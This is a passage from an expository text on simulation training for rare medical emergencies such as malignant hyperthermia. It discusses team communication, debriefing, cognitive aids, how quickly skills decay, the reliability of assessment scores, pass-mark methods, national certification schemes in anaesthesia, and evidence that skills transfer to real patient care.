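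The leader then assigns tasks according to what each person can do. The work has to be shared because dantrolene takes time to prepare. The starting dose in AORN's script is 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, or nine vials for a 70-kilogram patient (the lower starting dose in the Japanese guideline takes seven). If each vial takes a minute to dissolve, one person needs nine minutes and two people need about five. AORN advises having two people mix the drug if possible. Others can fetch ice and take blood samples in the meantime.

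*Closed-loop communication* is a way to make sure that someone hears an instruction and carries it out. For example, the leader asks a nurse by name to mix nine vials of dantrolene. The nurse repeats the instruction and reports back when the drug is ready. If the leader instead asks the whole room for dantrolene, several people may go to get it, or nobody may go.

Re-evaluation means checking whether the treatment is working and, if it isn't, questioning the plan. Once the Toledo students had recognised the reaction, they moved quickly to call for the emergency cart and prepare dantrolene, but most turned off the isoflurane last, and several left it running throughout. The simulated patient continued to deteriorate, and some students connected this with the gas only after an instructor prompted them. Stopping the gas takes a second and needs no help, so a leader who asked why the patient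 wasn't improving could easily have corrected the mistake.

Some evidence supports these habits. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of 19 six-person maternity teams that treated a simulated case of eclampsia, in which dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy leads to seizures. Teams that gave the treatment, magnesium sulphate, within ten minutes tended to have declared the emergency aloud sooner and used closed-loop communication more often. The correlations were 0.53 and 0.46 in size, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. The quicker teams also left the room less often, with a median of three exits against six for the slower teams.

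The teams' scores on a written knowledge test did not predict how quickly they gave the drug. With only 19 teams, the researchers could have missed a moderate link, so this is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. The findings on communication are also limited, because a team that already knows what to do may find it easier to speak clearly. Still, every team had to coordinate to use its members' knowledge to get the drug into the patient.

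### Debriefing

The case ends when the patient improves or time runs out, and the debriefing should follow immediately. The debriefing often takes longer than the simulation. AORN, for example, allows 10 to 15 minutes for the simulation and 40 minutes for the debriefing.

Quick and colleagues suggest starting points for discussing both the medicine and the teamwork. Participants can trace the order in which the signs appeared and discuss how dantrolene works. They can also ask whether people gave clear instructions and told each other about changes in the patient. After the knee case, it would be useful to ask the anaesthetist what he or she was thinking when turning up the ventilator, because the recording shows the action but not the reasoning that needs to change. Participants will answer honestly only if they do not expect to be humiliated, which is why Gandotra and Santos put psychological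 safety ahead of any particular debriefing technique.

Savoldelli and colleagues tested whether debriefing improves performance. They had 42 anaesthesia residents each manage a simulated cardiac arrest lasting about eight minutes, then randomly assigned them to three groups of 14. One group had no debriefing, another discussed its performance with instructors for about 20 minutes, and the third did the same with video clips of its performance. Every resident then managed a second arrest with a different cause. Two assessors who did not know which group each resident was in rated each performance on task management, teamwork, awareness of the situation and decision-making.

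Scores changed by about 1 per cent in the group without a debriefing, but rose by 15 per cent after a spoken debriefing and by 11 per cent after one with video. The difference between the two kinds of debriefing could be due to chance, so a hospital without cameras can still run useful sessions.

The experiment's design somewhat favoured debriefing. Instructors concentrated on the same kind of skills that the assessors then scored, and the second arrest took place the same day, so the result does not show how long the improvement lasted. The group with the spoken debriefing also started slightly lower (8.5 on a scale from 4 to 16, against 9.7 for the group with none), which left it more room to improve. But the group with no debriefing barely changed, which suggests that a programme may teach little if it puts people through a simulated crisis and sends them straight back to work.

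Welke (2009) concluded in *Personalized oral debriefing versus standardized multimedia instruction after patient crisis simulation* that computer-based teaching after a simulated crisis might work as well as a personal debriefing, and could help centres that lack trained instructors.

### How realistic the mannequin needs to be

The best-known comparison of mannequins is for *shoulder dystocia*, a childbirth emergency in which the baby's head has been born but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. The midwife or doctor has a few minutes to free it by changing the mother's position and using specific manoeuvres. Pulling too hard can injure the nerves to the baby's arm.

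Papageorgiou and colleagues report results for 132 midwives and doctors who trained on either a high-fidelity or a low-fidelity mannequin. Afterwards, 94 per cent of the high-fidelity group completed a simulated delivery, compared with 72 per cent of the low-fidelity group. The high-fidelity group also applied less force over the course of the delivery (2,030 newton-seconds against 2,916). Realism plausibly helps here because learners have to feel how the body resists.

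Before training, however, only 43 per cent of participants could deliver the baby. The simple mannequin therefore seems to have provided more than half of the improvement that the expensive one did. If the final test used the high-fidelity mannequin, people who had trained on it also had the advantage of familiar equipment.

The high-fidelity group did worse at calling for a paediatrician, who might be needed to resuscitate the baby. Only 22 per cent called, compared with 47 per cent of the low-fidelity group. The high-fidelity group may have finished so quickly that a call seemed unnecessary, or the better mannequin may have drawn their attention to their hands and away from the rest of the room. A programme meant to teach both the hands-on skills and the call for help should make the call an explicit objective and have someone play the paediatrician.

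Acting out a malignant hyperthermia case seems to teach more than reading about it. *Acquiring skills in malignant hyperthermia crisis management* describes a trial that randomly assigned 31 first-year anaesthesia residents to a realistic simulation or a case they worked through alone on a computer. The trial found the simulation better for both knowledge and skills. But a resident at a computer does not have to give orders or divide up tasks, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the lifelike mannequin and how much from practising with other people.

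### Checklists and other cognitive aids

A *cognitive aid* is anything that saves people from remembering each step under pressure, such as a poster, a phone app or a checklist. A scenario can teach people to use an aid and test whether the aid works.

Arriaga and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2013, in which 17 operating-room teams from three American institutions managed 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and relied on memory for the rest. Teams missed 6 per cent of the lifesaving steps with checklists and 23 per cent without. AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, a summary from a US government patient-safety site, reports that every team did better with checklists and that 97 per cent of participants would want staff to use one if they were the patient. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis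 management* reports that teams with checklists completed all seven key steps for malignant hyperthermia, including stopping the anaesthetic gas.

Because each team worked both with and without checklists, differences in ability between teams cannot explain the result. However, the teams knew which condition they were in, and some may have followed a checklist more carefully because researchers were watching. A checklist also cannot help until someone has recognised the emergency and picked up the right page. The Toledo students would not have known which page they needed for the first eight to ten minutes.

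Neville and colleagues asked a similar question about malignant hyperthermia alone. Their 30 residents worked in 15 pairs, each with a first-year and a third-year resident. Five pairs had a poster showing the steps, five had a phone app, and five had neither. The poster and app groups each averaged 83 out of 95 points for technical skill, and the group without an aid averaged 74.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers filled the groups in sequence rather than at random, and did not measure the residents' skills beforehand. The difference across all three groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and neither aid differed significantly from no aid when compared separately (p = 0.074 for both). The aids had a clearer effect on teamwork scores, which averaged 55 out of 60 with the poster, 57 with the app and 52 without an aid.

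The results suggest that the aids helped mainly by reminding residents of the less familiar steps. All three groups typically earned full marks for giving dantrolene, the well-known treatment for malignant hyperthermia, but the residents without an aid scored worse on ventilation and cooling.

### How a scenario can go wrong

A scenario can teach the wrong lesson if its clues are missing or contradictory. The AORN script is otherwise unusually complete, with sample forms, a medication list and a diagram for mixing the drug. But the patient is booked for an ankle operation, while the instructions call for draping the mannequin for an appendectomy. A careful nurse could stop the scenario to ask whether the team was about to perform the wrong operation.

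The signs of the reaction also appear in an odd order. The patient's temperature is already 39 °C two minutes into the scenario and 42 °C a minute later, although the script's own treatment chart lists fever as a possible late sign. The chart also lists body stiffness, which neither the mannequin nor any actor's line conveys. The patient is on pure oxygen from the start, so a team cannot practise switching to it.

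A scenario that starts with fever may reinforce a mistake beginners already make. In the Toledo case, carbon dioxide and heart rate rose first, but temperature was the first sign the students noticed. The condition's name probably encourages people to look for heat. A scenario in which carbon dioxide climbs while the temperature is still normal would teach beginners to worry sooner.

Another problem is that participants learn what to expect. Neville and colleagues gave all their residents a two-hour class on malignant hyperthermia a week before the simulation, and the typical pair in every group earned full marks for recognising it. Those marks are little evidence of whether the residents would have recognised it during ordinary work. Participants can also tell colleagues what happens in the simulation. Savoldelli and colleagues had participants sign confidentiality agreements, and used two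 different causes of cardiac arrest so that nobody could repeat the treatment from the first case.

It helps to have several scenarios that begin the same way. Both of Gaba and colleagues' cases open with five quiet minutes, then the heart rate and blood pressure rise, and extra heartbeats follow. One patient is developing malignant hyperthermia and the other has a problem with the blood supply to the heart, so a participant cannot tell from the opening which treatment to prepare. A programme can also include cases in which the carbon dioxide rises for a harmless reason or nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, participants may learn to expect a catastrophe about ten minutes into every simulation.

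Participants can also pick up habits that work only in the simulator. If the instructor gives credit for saying "I'm hyperventilating the patient", nobody has to set the ventilator correctly. Neville and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which more than half of the participants hyperventilated the patient improperly, a fault that Neville and colleagues' scoring could not detect. If help arrives ten seconds after every call and dantrolene is always on a cart outside the door, a team may never learn to allow for the delays of a real emergency.

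Compressing time causes a similar problem. In Gaba and colleagues' outline, the patient's temperature rises by six degrees in about ten minutes, whereas the Mayo Clinic patient's reached 40.8 °C three hours into his anaesthetic. Compression keeps the session short, and some real reactions are fast. But an anaesthetist who has seen only the fast version might dismiss a slow rise in carbon dioxide that continues for an hour. Instructors can explain the compression in the debriefing and occasionally run a case at a realistic pace.

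### How fast the skills fade

Even a well-designed scenario has a limited effect if participants go through it only once. In *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, Ansquer, Mesnier and colleagues (2019) tested 107 emergency doctors in France and French Guiana on a mannequin of an unconscious three-month-old baby. Of these, 88 had passed the same course at different times, and 19 had never taken it.

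| Time since the course | Median score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 85 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 70 |
| 2 to 4 years | 70 |
| 4 years or more | 35 |
| Never took it | 35 |

Four years after the course, no measurable benefit remained. Years of clinical experience did not predict the score either, presumably because emergency doctors who mostly see adults rarely practise these procedures on babies. Self-confidence did not indicate skill, as doctors trained at least four years earlier rated theirs at 6 out of 10 and those trained in the previous six months rated theirs at 5.

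Ansquer and colleagues tested different people at each interval, so differences between the groups could account for some of the decline. The most recently trained doctors also took longer to start ventilating the baby, at 93 seconds compared with 61 for the untrained. They completed more of the steps that come before ventilation, so they could score high for completeness despite being slower at the most urgent step, a delay that could matter for a baby who is not breathing adequately.

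Some skills last better. *Management of shoulder dystocia* (2007) followed 122 midwives and doctors from six British hospitals after a 40-minute workshop. Before the workshop, 49 per cent could complete the simulated delivery. This rose to 82 per cent three weeks afterwards, 84 per cent at six months and at least 85 per cent at a year. The final figure covers only the 82 people who came back. Because each test was also practice, they had not gone a full year without rehearsal.

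Three weeks after the workshop, 21 participants still could not deliver the baby, and the researchers offered them individual teaching. Of the 14 in this group who returned after a year, 11 succeeded. The researchers thought yearly training was adequate for people who were already proficient, and that others should practise more often until they acquired the skill.

A skill that depends on speed can fade within two months. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* describes nursing students in the Philippines who learned to start a newborn breathing with a bag and mask, which they should do within 60 seconds of birth. They averaged 56 seconds after training and 84 seconds two months later. Two months after a refresher, they averaged 70 seconds, which was still too slow, though they had lost less of their speed. Students who took the refresher by video did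 about as well as those who attended in person.

With results this varied, experts disagree about how often to repeat training. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* cites some studies in which skills lasted 14 months and others in which they had declined after six months. *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality* reports that European resuscitation guidelines recommend training every two years, but that nobody has established the best interval.

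### Planning the repeats

Almost everyone trained for a very rare emergency will forget the training before needing it. The average British anaesthetist handles about 180 anaesthetics a year, or 720 in four years. At the Mayo Clinic's rate of one case of malignant hyperthermia in 98,000, the chance of seeing a case in that time is about 0.7 per cent. If skill in treating it faded as quickly as the French doctors' skills did, more than 99 per cent of anaesthetists who took a single course would lose the benefit before seeing a patient who needed it. A hospital that wants its staff to be ready on any given day therefore has to pay for repeat training as well as the first course.

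Repeat sessions can differ from the original course. Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019), in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, divide training into initial, maintenance, booster and refresher sessions, according to how competent the learner still is and how often and intensively they practise. Someone who can still mix dantrolene correctly may need only a few minutes with the vials, while someone who has forgotten how to recognise the reaction needs a full case, preferably with a different patient and a different opening.

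Shorter sessions also save money on staff time. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that releasing staff from their normal work accounted for about 89 per cent of the yearly cost of obstetric emergency training at a hospital in Bristol. A ten-minute drill at the start of a shift, in the staff's own operating theatre, takes them away from patients for much less time than a day at a simulation centre.

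## Scoring performance and setting a pass mark

A programme that tailors repeat training to the skills each person has retained needs a way to measure those skills. If the results also determine who may practise, the programme needs a pass mark.

### Turning a performance into a score

Suppose an anaesthetist recognises malignant hyperthermia late, gives the right dose of dantrolene, and never asks the surgeon to stop. An assessor can score this by counting the correct actions or by judging the performance as a whole. Matthew Weinger and colleagues did both in a 2017 study of experienced American anaesthetists. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues used part of the same data in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (2021) to work out how stable such scores are.

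Scoring by counting actions requires a list of *critical performance elements*, the actions that experts agreed beforehand a doctor must take in a given scenario. Weinger's team asked ten anaesthetists who helped run the national examinations to draw up the list through a *Delphi process*, in which experts vote separately, see how the group voted, and vote again until they largely agree. The anaesthetists settled on 72 elements for four scenarios, 16 to 20 for each.

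Raters then marked each element as done or not done. This is fairly easy to do consistently, but all elements counted equally, and timing did not affect the score. A team that gave dantrolene in minute four would score the same for that element as a team that gave it in minute nineteen.

Overall ratings can take timing and importance into account. Raters placed each performance in a poor, medium or excellent band, then chose low, medium or high within the band, which gave a score from 1 to 9. They rated technical performance (diagnosis and treatment) separately from behaviour. They also scored four behavioural skills individually: vigilance, decision-making, communication and teamwork. Written descriptions of poor and excellent behaviour defined the ends of the scale.

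Finally, raters judged, yes or no, whether the person had performed at the level of a board-certified anaesthetist, one who has passed the specialty's national examinations.

The raters had two days of training and then individual coaching. To qualify, they had to match an expert panel's scores on practice recordings, exactly for the critical elements and within one point for the behavioural skills. Seven of the nine candidates managed it. Even so, their agreement varied with the kind of score:

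| Score for the anaesthetist in charge | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Critical performance elements | 0.85 |
| Overall behavioural rating | 0.83 |
| Overall technical rating | 0.72 |
| Four behavioural skills | 0.66 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | κ = 0.48 |

In every row, 1 would mean perfect agreement. The verdict needs a different statistic, kappa (κ), because two raters who decided by tossing a coin would still agree half the time. Kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

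κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Raters reached different verdicts on 11 of the 39 performances used to check their agreement. Weinger and colleagues suggested that raters may have weighed technical skill and behaviour differently, and that the instructions did not define the standard precisely enough. Such disagreement is a serious problem for an examination, which has to produce the same kind of verdict.

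### How experienced anaesthetists performed

The study's 263 participants were attending courses at eight simulation centres to maintain their certification. Each took charge of at least one 20-minute emergency between November 2012 and June 2014, and the team had 284 usable recordings. The four emergencies were:

- a toxic reaction to local anaesthetic, leading to collapse
- hidden bleeding during keyhole surgery
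- malignant hyperthermia in the recovery room
- an unstable heart rhythm followed by a heart attack

Participants completed 81 per cent of the critical elements, but in 46 per cent of the encounters they missed at least four. Raters placed 30 per cent of technical performances and 25 per cent of behavioural performances in the poor band. They judged that the anaesthetist had not performed at the expected level in 30 per cent of the encounters.

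Some of the omissions were serious. Almost a fifth of the participants in the heart scenario did not use an electric shock to correct the unstable rhythm. A similar share in the bleeding scenario did not ask the surgeon to open the abdomen. Some participants did not give dantrolene to a patient with obvious malignant hyperthermia.

Checklist scores and verdicts sometimes conflicted. Participants completed a larger share of the critical elements in the local anaesthetic scenario (85 per cent) than in any other, yet it also had the highest percentage of failing verdicts (43 per cent). A programme that used only the checklist would have ranked it as the best handled of the four emergencies. Because the elements were unweighted, a participant could complete most of them and still miss the most important one.

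A second anaesthetist usually helped. The second anaesthetist waited out of sight and joined when called, but no earlier than the ninth minute, or at the twelfth minute if not called. Of the anaesthetists who had failed on their own, 34 per cent were in a pair that passed. Only one anaesthetist who had passed alone was in a pair that failed. The share of poor technical ratings fell from 30 to 21 per cent, and the share of poor behavioural ratings fell from 25 to 14 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from the later timing, since the diagnosis can become clearer as a patient deteriorates.

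The 30 per cent failure rate may be too high or too low an estimate for anaesthetists in general. Participants were working with strangers in an unfamiliar room, and might have done better in their own hospitals. But they were also younger than the average board-certified anaesthetist and more likely to work in a teaching hospital, and younger participants scored better. The scoring was also lenient, because a performance watched by several raters failed only if all of them failed it.

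Weinger and colleagues warned against using the results to judge individual doctors' competence, because they had measured a population and they considered one scenario inadequate for that purpose.

### Why performance depends on the case

Eighteen of the participants took charge of a second emergency, so Sinz and colleagues could compare each doctor's two performances. All eighteen managed the local anaesthetic reaction. Ten also managed malignant hyperthermia, and the other eight managed the bleeding.

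The correlation between a doctor's two scores was only 0.21 for behaviour and 0.22 for technical performance, so one score accounts for about 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Two raters watching the same performance agreed much better, with correlations of 0.69 for behaviour and 0.57 for technical performance.

Low correlations are unsurprising for technical skill, because someone who knows the dose of dantrolene by heart may never have treated a reaction to local anaesthetic. Sinz and colleagues had expected behaviour to carry over better, since every emergency requires clear instructions and good use of help. It did not, possibly because people find it hard to give clear instructions when they don't know what is wrong.

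With only 18 people, a measured correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, which is too wide a range to settle the matter. But *A simulation-based acute skills performance assessment for anesthesia training* tested 43 trainees on six exercises and also found that their ability varied markedly with the content of the exercise.

### How many scenarios a stable score needs

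*Reliability* is how far a score would stay the same with other raters or other scenarios. *Generalisability theory* estimates it by dividing the variation in scores according to its source. When every doctor faces the same scenarios and the same raters score all of them, the reliability coefficient is

G = A / (A + B/s + C/r + D/(s × r)),

where:

- A is the variation between doctors in general ability
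- B is the variation that arises because some doctors do better in one scenario and others in another
- C is the variation that arises because raters rank the doctors differently
- D is the variation that remains unexplained
- s is the number of scenarios, and r is the number of raters

Only A is what the examiner wants to measure. More scenarios shrink B, and more raters shrink C. For behaviour in the local anaesthetic and malignant hyperthermia pairing, Sinz and colleagues estimated A as 1.10, B as 2.14, C as 0.42 and D as 0.81. With two scenarios and two raters,

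G = 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.07 + 0.21 + 0.20) = 0.43.

Most assessments aim for a G of at least 0.70. With ten scenarios, B/s falls to 0.21 and G just reaches 0.70. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for each of the study's estimates. The last column is for an examination with a new pair of raters for every scenario.

| Scenarios and skill | A | B | C | D | Needed with the same two raters | Needed with a new pair each time |
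|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local anaesthetic and malignant hyperthermia, behaviour | 1.10 | 2.14 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 10 | 6 |
| Local anaesthetic and malignant hyperthermia, technical | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 18 | 7 |
| Local anaesthetic and bleeding, behaviour | 0.69 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.99 | Never reaches 0.70 | 8 |
| Local anaesthetic and bleeding, technical | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.14 | Never reaches 0.70 | 12 |

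The bleeding pairing never reaches 0.70 with the same two raters, however many scenarios they watch, because their personal preferences affect every score. For behaviour, G cannot rise above 0.60. Using new raters for each scenario averages out those preferences, so an examination board can make scores much more reliable just by changing who watches which recording.

Sinz and colleagues conclude that a reliable score would need more than 20 scenarios with two raters. Averaged over the four rows, 20 scenarios give a G of about 0.65. High-stakes examinations usually aim for 0.80, which would take 40 scenarios even in the most favourable row. At 20 minutes each, ten scenarios take more than three hours and 40 take more than 13, not counting time for briefing or changing the room.

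Studies of trainees have needed fewer scenarios. Blum, Muret-Wagstaff and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Assessment to Reliably Identify Key Resident Performance Attributes*, reached a reliability of 0.70 with seven scenarios. Fleming, McMullen and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-based evaluation of anaesthesia residents*, tested 17 residents and judged that four scenarios with two raters best balanced accuracy and cost.

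These results can all be correct, because G depends on who takes the test. Trainees at different stages probably differ from one another more than qualified specialists do, which makes A larger. If A doubled in the first row of the table and nothing else changed, four scenarios would be enough instead of ten. Shorter, simpler cases can also give steadier scores, though they are somewhat less realistic. A board therefore needs an estimate from its own candidates and scenarios, preferably based on far more than the eight or ten people tested for each row.

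### Choosing the pass mark

Even when scoring is perfectly repeatable, examiners still have to decide what score is enough to pass. They use several methods, all of which depend on expert judgement.

In the *Angoff method*, experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person would complete each item. If the estimates for a ten-item checklist add up to 7.4, the pass mark is 74 per cent. Experts can find this difficult because they have to picture someone they have never seen.

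*Borderline regression* sets the pass mark from real performances. Examiners give every candidate a detailed score and an overall grade, such as "fail", "borderline" or "pass". A statistician fits a line relating the two, and the detailed score that matches "borderline" on that line becomes the pass mark. The line averages over all the candidates, including any whose performance examiners disagree about.

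RACP's *AFRM Examination pass rates* shows both methods at work in an Australasian examination for rehabilitation doctors. The examiners use borderline regression for stations with a live role player and a modified Angoff method for written ones. Candidates have to pass six of the ten stations. Their total must also reach the combined pass mark plus one *standard error of measurement*, which is the typical size of the error in a score:

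standard error = spread of scores × √(1 − reliability).

If candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of measurement is 5.5 points at a reliability of 0.70 and 7.5 points at 0.43. A candidate who scores 75 when the pass mark is 70 could easily score below 70 on another day. If the pass mark is raised by one standard error, fewer unready candidates pass by luck, but more competent ones fail.

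The pass mark must also allow for differences in difficulty between scenarios. The eight doctors in the bleeding pairing averaged 5.9 out of 9 for behaviour in the bleeding scenario and 3.2 in the local anaesthetic one. With a fixed pass mark of 5, a doctor with these average scores would pass the first scenario and fail the second. G does not reflect this difference, because it measures how consistently a test ranks people who all face the same scenarios.

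### Canada's mandatory scenarios

*Certification* is a formal statement by a responsible body that a person may do a defined task under defined conditions. Canadian anaesthesia residents must pass five standardised mannequin scenarios before the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada will certify them. They take the scenarios at their own hospitals' simulation centres, and local raters score their performance live or from video.

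A task force with members from all 17 Canadian residency programmes chose the topics from 64 suggestions made in a national survey. It looked for important events that programmes taught or assessed poorly and that needed a full-body mannequin. Seven topics met its standard, and it began with five of them.

At least two raters give each resident an overall rating, using a checklist of 10 to 16 items as a guide. A resident needs a rating of 4 or more to pass. Some items are mandatory, and a resident who misses one fails the scenario. The task force made an item mandatory only if every member agreed.

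In the first national round (2014–15), 114 senior residents took one scenario and 79 per cent passed. The pass rate was 83 per cent among fifth-year residents and 64 per cent among fourth-years. This difference is reasonable evidence that the rating detects something people gain through training, but it is not evidence that 4 is the right pass mark, because 3 or 5 might separate the two years just as well.

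Residents who fail can have more training and try again, which greatly affects what a pass means. Suppose a resident has an 83 per cent chance of passing each scenario, and the results are independent. The chance of passing all five at the first attempt is 0.83^5, or 39 per cent. If the resident can retake each scenario once, the chance rises to 86 per cent, even if they learn nothing in between. Retakes suit a scheme meant to bring everyone up to standard, but the certifying body should record first attempts, which are better evidence of how a resident would cope without warning.

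### Israel's critical items

Israel's board examination initially had five practical stations, covering trauma, resuscitation, crises in the operating room, regional anaesthesia (numbing part of the body) and mechanical ventilation. The stations were at first a small part of the oral examination and later became a requirement. Among the first 104 candidates, pass rates ranged from 70 per cent in resuscitation to 91 per cent in regional anaesthesia. Examiners' checklist scores agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.89.

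*Construct Validity and Generalizability of Simulation-Based Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scenarios*, by Sidi, Gravenstein and Lampotang, describes a pass rule that requires candidates to complete 70 per cent of the checklist, including every item marked as critical. Candidates therefore cannot make up for a dangerous omission with many minor successes, as they can under the unweighted American checklist.

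The rule also makes the pass rate depend heavily on how many items are critical. Sidi and colleagues tried six of the Israeli scenarios on 50 residents in Florida. The residents made more errors in the operating-room scenarios (34 per cent of items) than in the resuscitation ones (16 per cent), yet they passed the operating-room scenarios more often. The operating-room scenarios had two or three critical items each, while the resuscitation scenarios had eleven. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of completing each critical item, independently of the others, would complete both items in a set of two 90 per cent of the time, but all the items in a set of eleven only 57 per cent of the time.

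Across all the scenarios, final-year residents passed 11 of 22 attempts, and residents two years behind them passed 2 of 23. As in Canada, this difference supports the scoring more than the exact pass mark. One examiner, who had helped create the Israeli test, scored every resident, so the study could not show whether other raters would have agreed.

Until recently, some Israeli departments ran more than 20 simulations during a residency and others ran none, according to the European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care (ESAIC). A candidate from a department that ran none could lose marks in the examination because they were unfamiliar with mannequins. Since January 2026, residents have had to complete 15 training simulations, three a year.

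### The American practical examination

*OSCE in Anesthesiology* reports that the American Board of Anesthesiology added a practical examination in March 2018, and that candidates must pass both the practical and oral examinations to become certified. The practical examination is an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of short, timed tasks. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ABA APPLIED Exam Resources* lists seven eight-minute stations, four on communication and three on technical skills.

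The tasks in the American Board of Anesthesiology's *OSCE Content Outline* include obtaining consent, explaining a complication to a patient, and finding blood vessels with ultrasound. They do not include leading the response to a full emergency on a mannequin. The closest task is reading a simulated monitor, where a candidate might recognise malignant hyperthermia from the carbon dioxide and temperature readings but would not have to organise a team to treat it.

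This may change. The American Board of Anesthesiology (2026) announced in August that every candidate in 2027 will face an eighth station, on either airway management or team-based skills. The scores will not affect anyone's result, and the board will use them to evaluate the new stations. Testing the stations under real examination conditions before they count is sensible, because Weinger's raters agreed poorly on team verdicts (κ = 0.27).

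Examiners score most performances remotely and spend about 12 minutes on each, according to the American Board of Anesthesiology's *Examiner Handbook* (2026). Before a week of scoring, they complete a 15-minute online training module, and new examiners also receive mentoring. Weinger's raters trained for much longer, but they judged longer and more complicated cases. Neither the handbook nor the content outline gives a numerical pass mark or explains how the board sets one.

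Weinger's participants were in a different part of the American system, taking courses for anaesthetists who were already certified. These courses were for learning, and their organisers did not use them to judge competence.

### Readiness for emergencies that nobody staged

The University of Alberta's *Simulation Program* describes the Canadian scenarios as a formal assessment of "independent practice readiness". Independent practice includes far more than five emergencies, so the description holds only if passing the staged ones is evidence of how a candidate would handle the others.

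There is a reasonable case for this. A resident who calls for help early, shares out the work and questions a failing plan is using habits that apply in any crisis. Passing several different scenarios is also better evidence than passing one. Some emergencies share much of their treatment, so a resident who manages a cardiac arrest caused by bleeding will probably give good chest compressions in an arrest caused by anaphylaxis.

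The first of these arguments is the most important, because it could apply to emergencies that have no treatment in common. Sinz and colleagues' results also weaken it the most, because behaviour carried over no better than technical skill. The APSF experiment fits this pattern too, since practising the same emergency helped more than practising a different one.

Five passes are also a small sample. Even if the five scenarios were a random selection from all the emergencies an anaesthetist might face, five first-time passes would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a resident who would mishandle more than 45 per cent of emergencies. This figure comes from the formula for a clean record, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because the rule of three is too rough for a sample this small. Ruling out a resident who would mishandle more than 10 per cent would take 29 passes.

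The Canadian task force chose important events that programmes taught or assessed poorly, so its scenarios were not a random sample either. If these events are harder than most emergencies, a pass is stronger evidence than the calculation implies. But programmes have a strong incentive to teach compulsory scenarios, and residents may become better at these five than at other emergencies.

A certifying body could test the assumption by staging an emergency that residents had no reason to prepare for, soon after they passed the compulsory scenarios. If residents who passed comfortably handled the surprise better than those who passed narrowly or needed a retake, that would support some of the wider meaning that the University of Alberta gives the certificate. If not, the certificate should list the emergencies that the resident has managed.

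## Checking whether the training improves real care

A resident can pass every scenario required for a certificate by treating only mannequins. The training benefits patients only if the skill carries over to real work, which researchers call *transfer*.

Researchers often sort the evidence with the Kirkpatrick model, a four-level scheme for evaluating any kind of training. *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes* (Zanin, Poletto and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that divides the top level in two.

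| Level | What researchers measure | Example for malignant hyperthermia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Participants' opinion of the course | Residents rate the drill as useful |
| 2. Learning | Knowledge and skill after the course | Residents give dantrolene sooner in a second simulated case |
| 3. Behaviour | What participants do in clinical practice | An anaesthetist calls for help early in a real case |
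| 4a. System results | How well the hospital delivers care | The hospital's usual delay before the first dose gets shorter |
| 4b. Patient results | Illness, injury and death | Fewer patients die |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. People can enjoy a course and learn little from it, or learn a skill in the simulator and never use it on the ward. The experiments on debriefing and on crisis checklists measured nothing above level 2. Studies at the higher levels are harder to run because researchers have to wait for real patients and cannot control what else changes in the meantime.

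### Performance with real patients

During many heart operations, a bypass machine pumps the patient's blood and adds oxygen to it. At the end, the team weans the patient off the machine so that the heart and lungs take over again. In *Simulation-based training improves physicians' performance in patient care*, Bruppacher and colleagues (2010) recruited 20 senior anaesthesia trainees who had little experience of weaning. Each trainee weaned one patient as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the trainees to two hours in either a realistic simulator or an interactive seminar. Each trainee weaned a second patient within two weeks and a third at five weeks.

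The two groups started about equal. After the teaching, the simulator group completed 90 per cent of the expected actions and the seminar group 75 per cent. At five weeks, the figures were 93 and 77 per cent. The simulator group also scored higher for teamwork and decision-making both times. The seminar lasted as long as the simulator session, so extra teaching time cannot explain the difference.

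This is good evidence of transfer, although it comes from only 20 people. The researchers could run the trial because weaning is scheduled, so they knew when to watch. Malignant hyperthermia reactions can't be scheduled, so researchers can't arrange to observe a trainee managing one two weeks after a course.

Cardiac arrests also arrive unannounced, but a large hospital has enough of them to study. At Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, second-year residents in internal medicine practised resuscitation on a mannequin, and researchers then reviewed the records of real arrests that the residents had led. They checked four steps: starting basic life support, giving the right first drug, giving the right later drugs, and using electrical treatment properly. Didwania, McGaghie and colleagues (2011), in *Progress Toward Improving the Quality of Cardiac Arrest Medical Team Responses*, give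 the results for two periods:

| Year | Second-year residents | Third-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 68% of steps correct (simulator-trained) | 44% (not simulator-trained) |
| 2008 | 86% (simulator-trained) | 88% (simulator-trained a year or more earlier) |

The 2004 comparison is stronger than its lack of random assignment suggests, because the third-years should have had the advantage. They had an extra year of experience and had recently taken a standard resuscitation course.

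By 2008, both groups had trained on the simulator, and the third-years had apparently kept their skills for 12 to 18 months. But the 2008 residents averaged 87 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the simulator-trained residents of 2004, although the 2008 course was two hours shorter. Didwania and colleagues suggest that simpler resuscitation guidelines may have helped, or that residents had learned from trained colleagues before taking the course. The 19-point rise came without any improvement in the course, and was almost as large as the 24-point gap between trained and untrained residents in 2004. If the hospital had introduced the simulator between those years and compared scores before and after, it could have credited the simulator with the whole rise.

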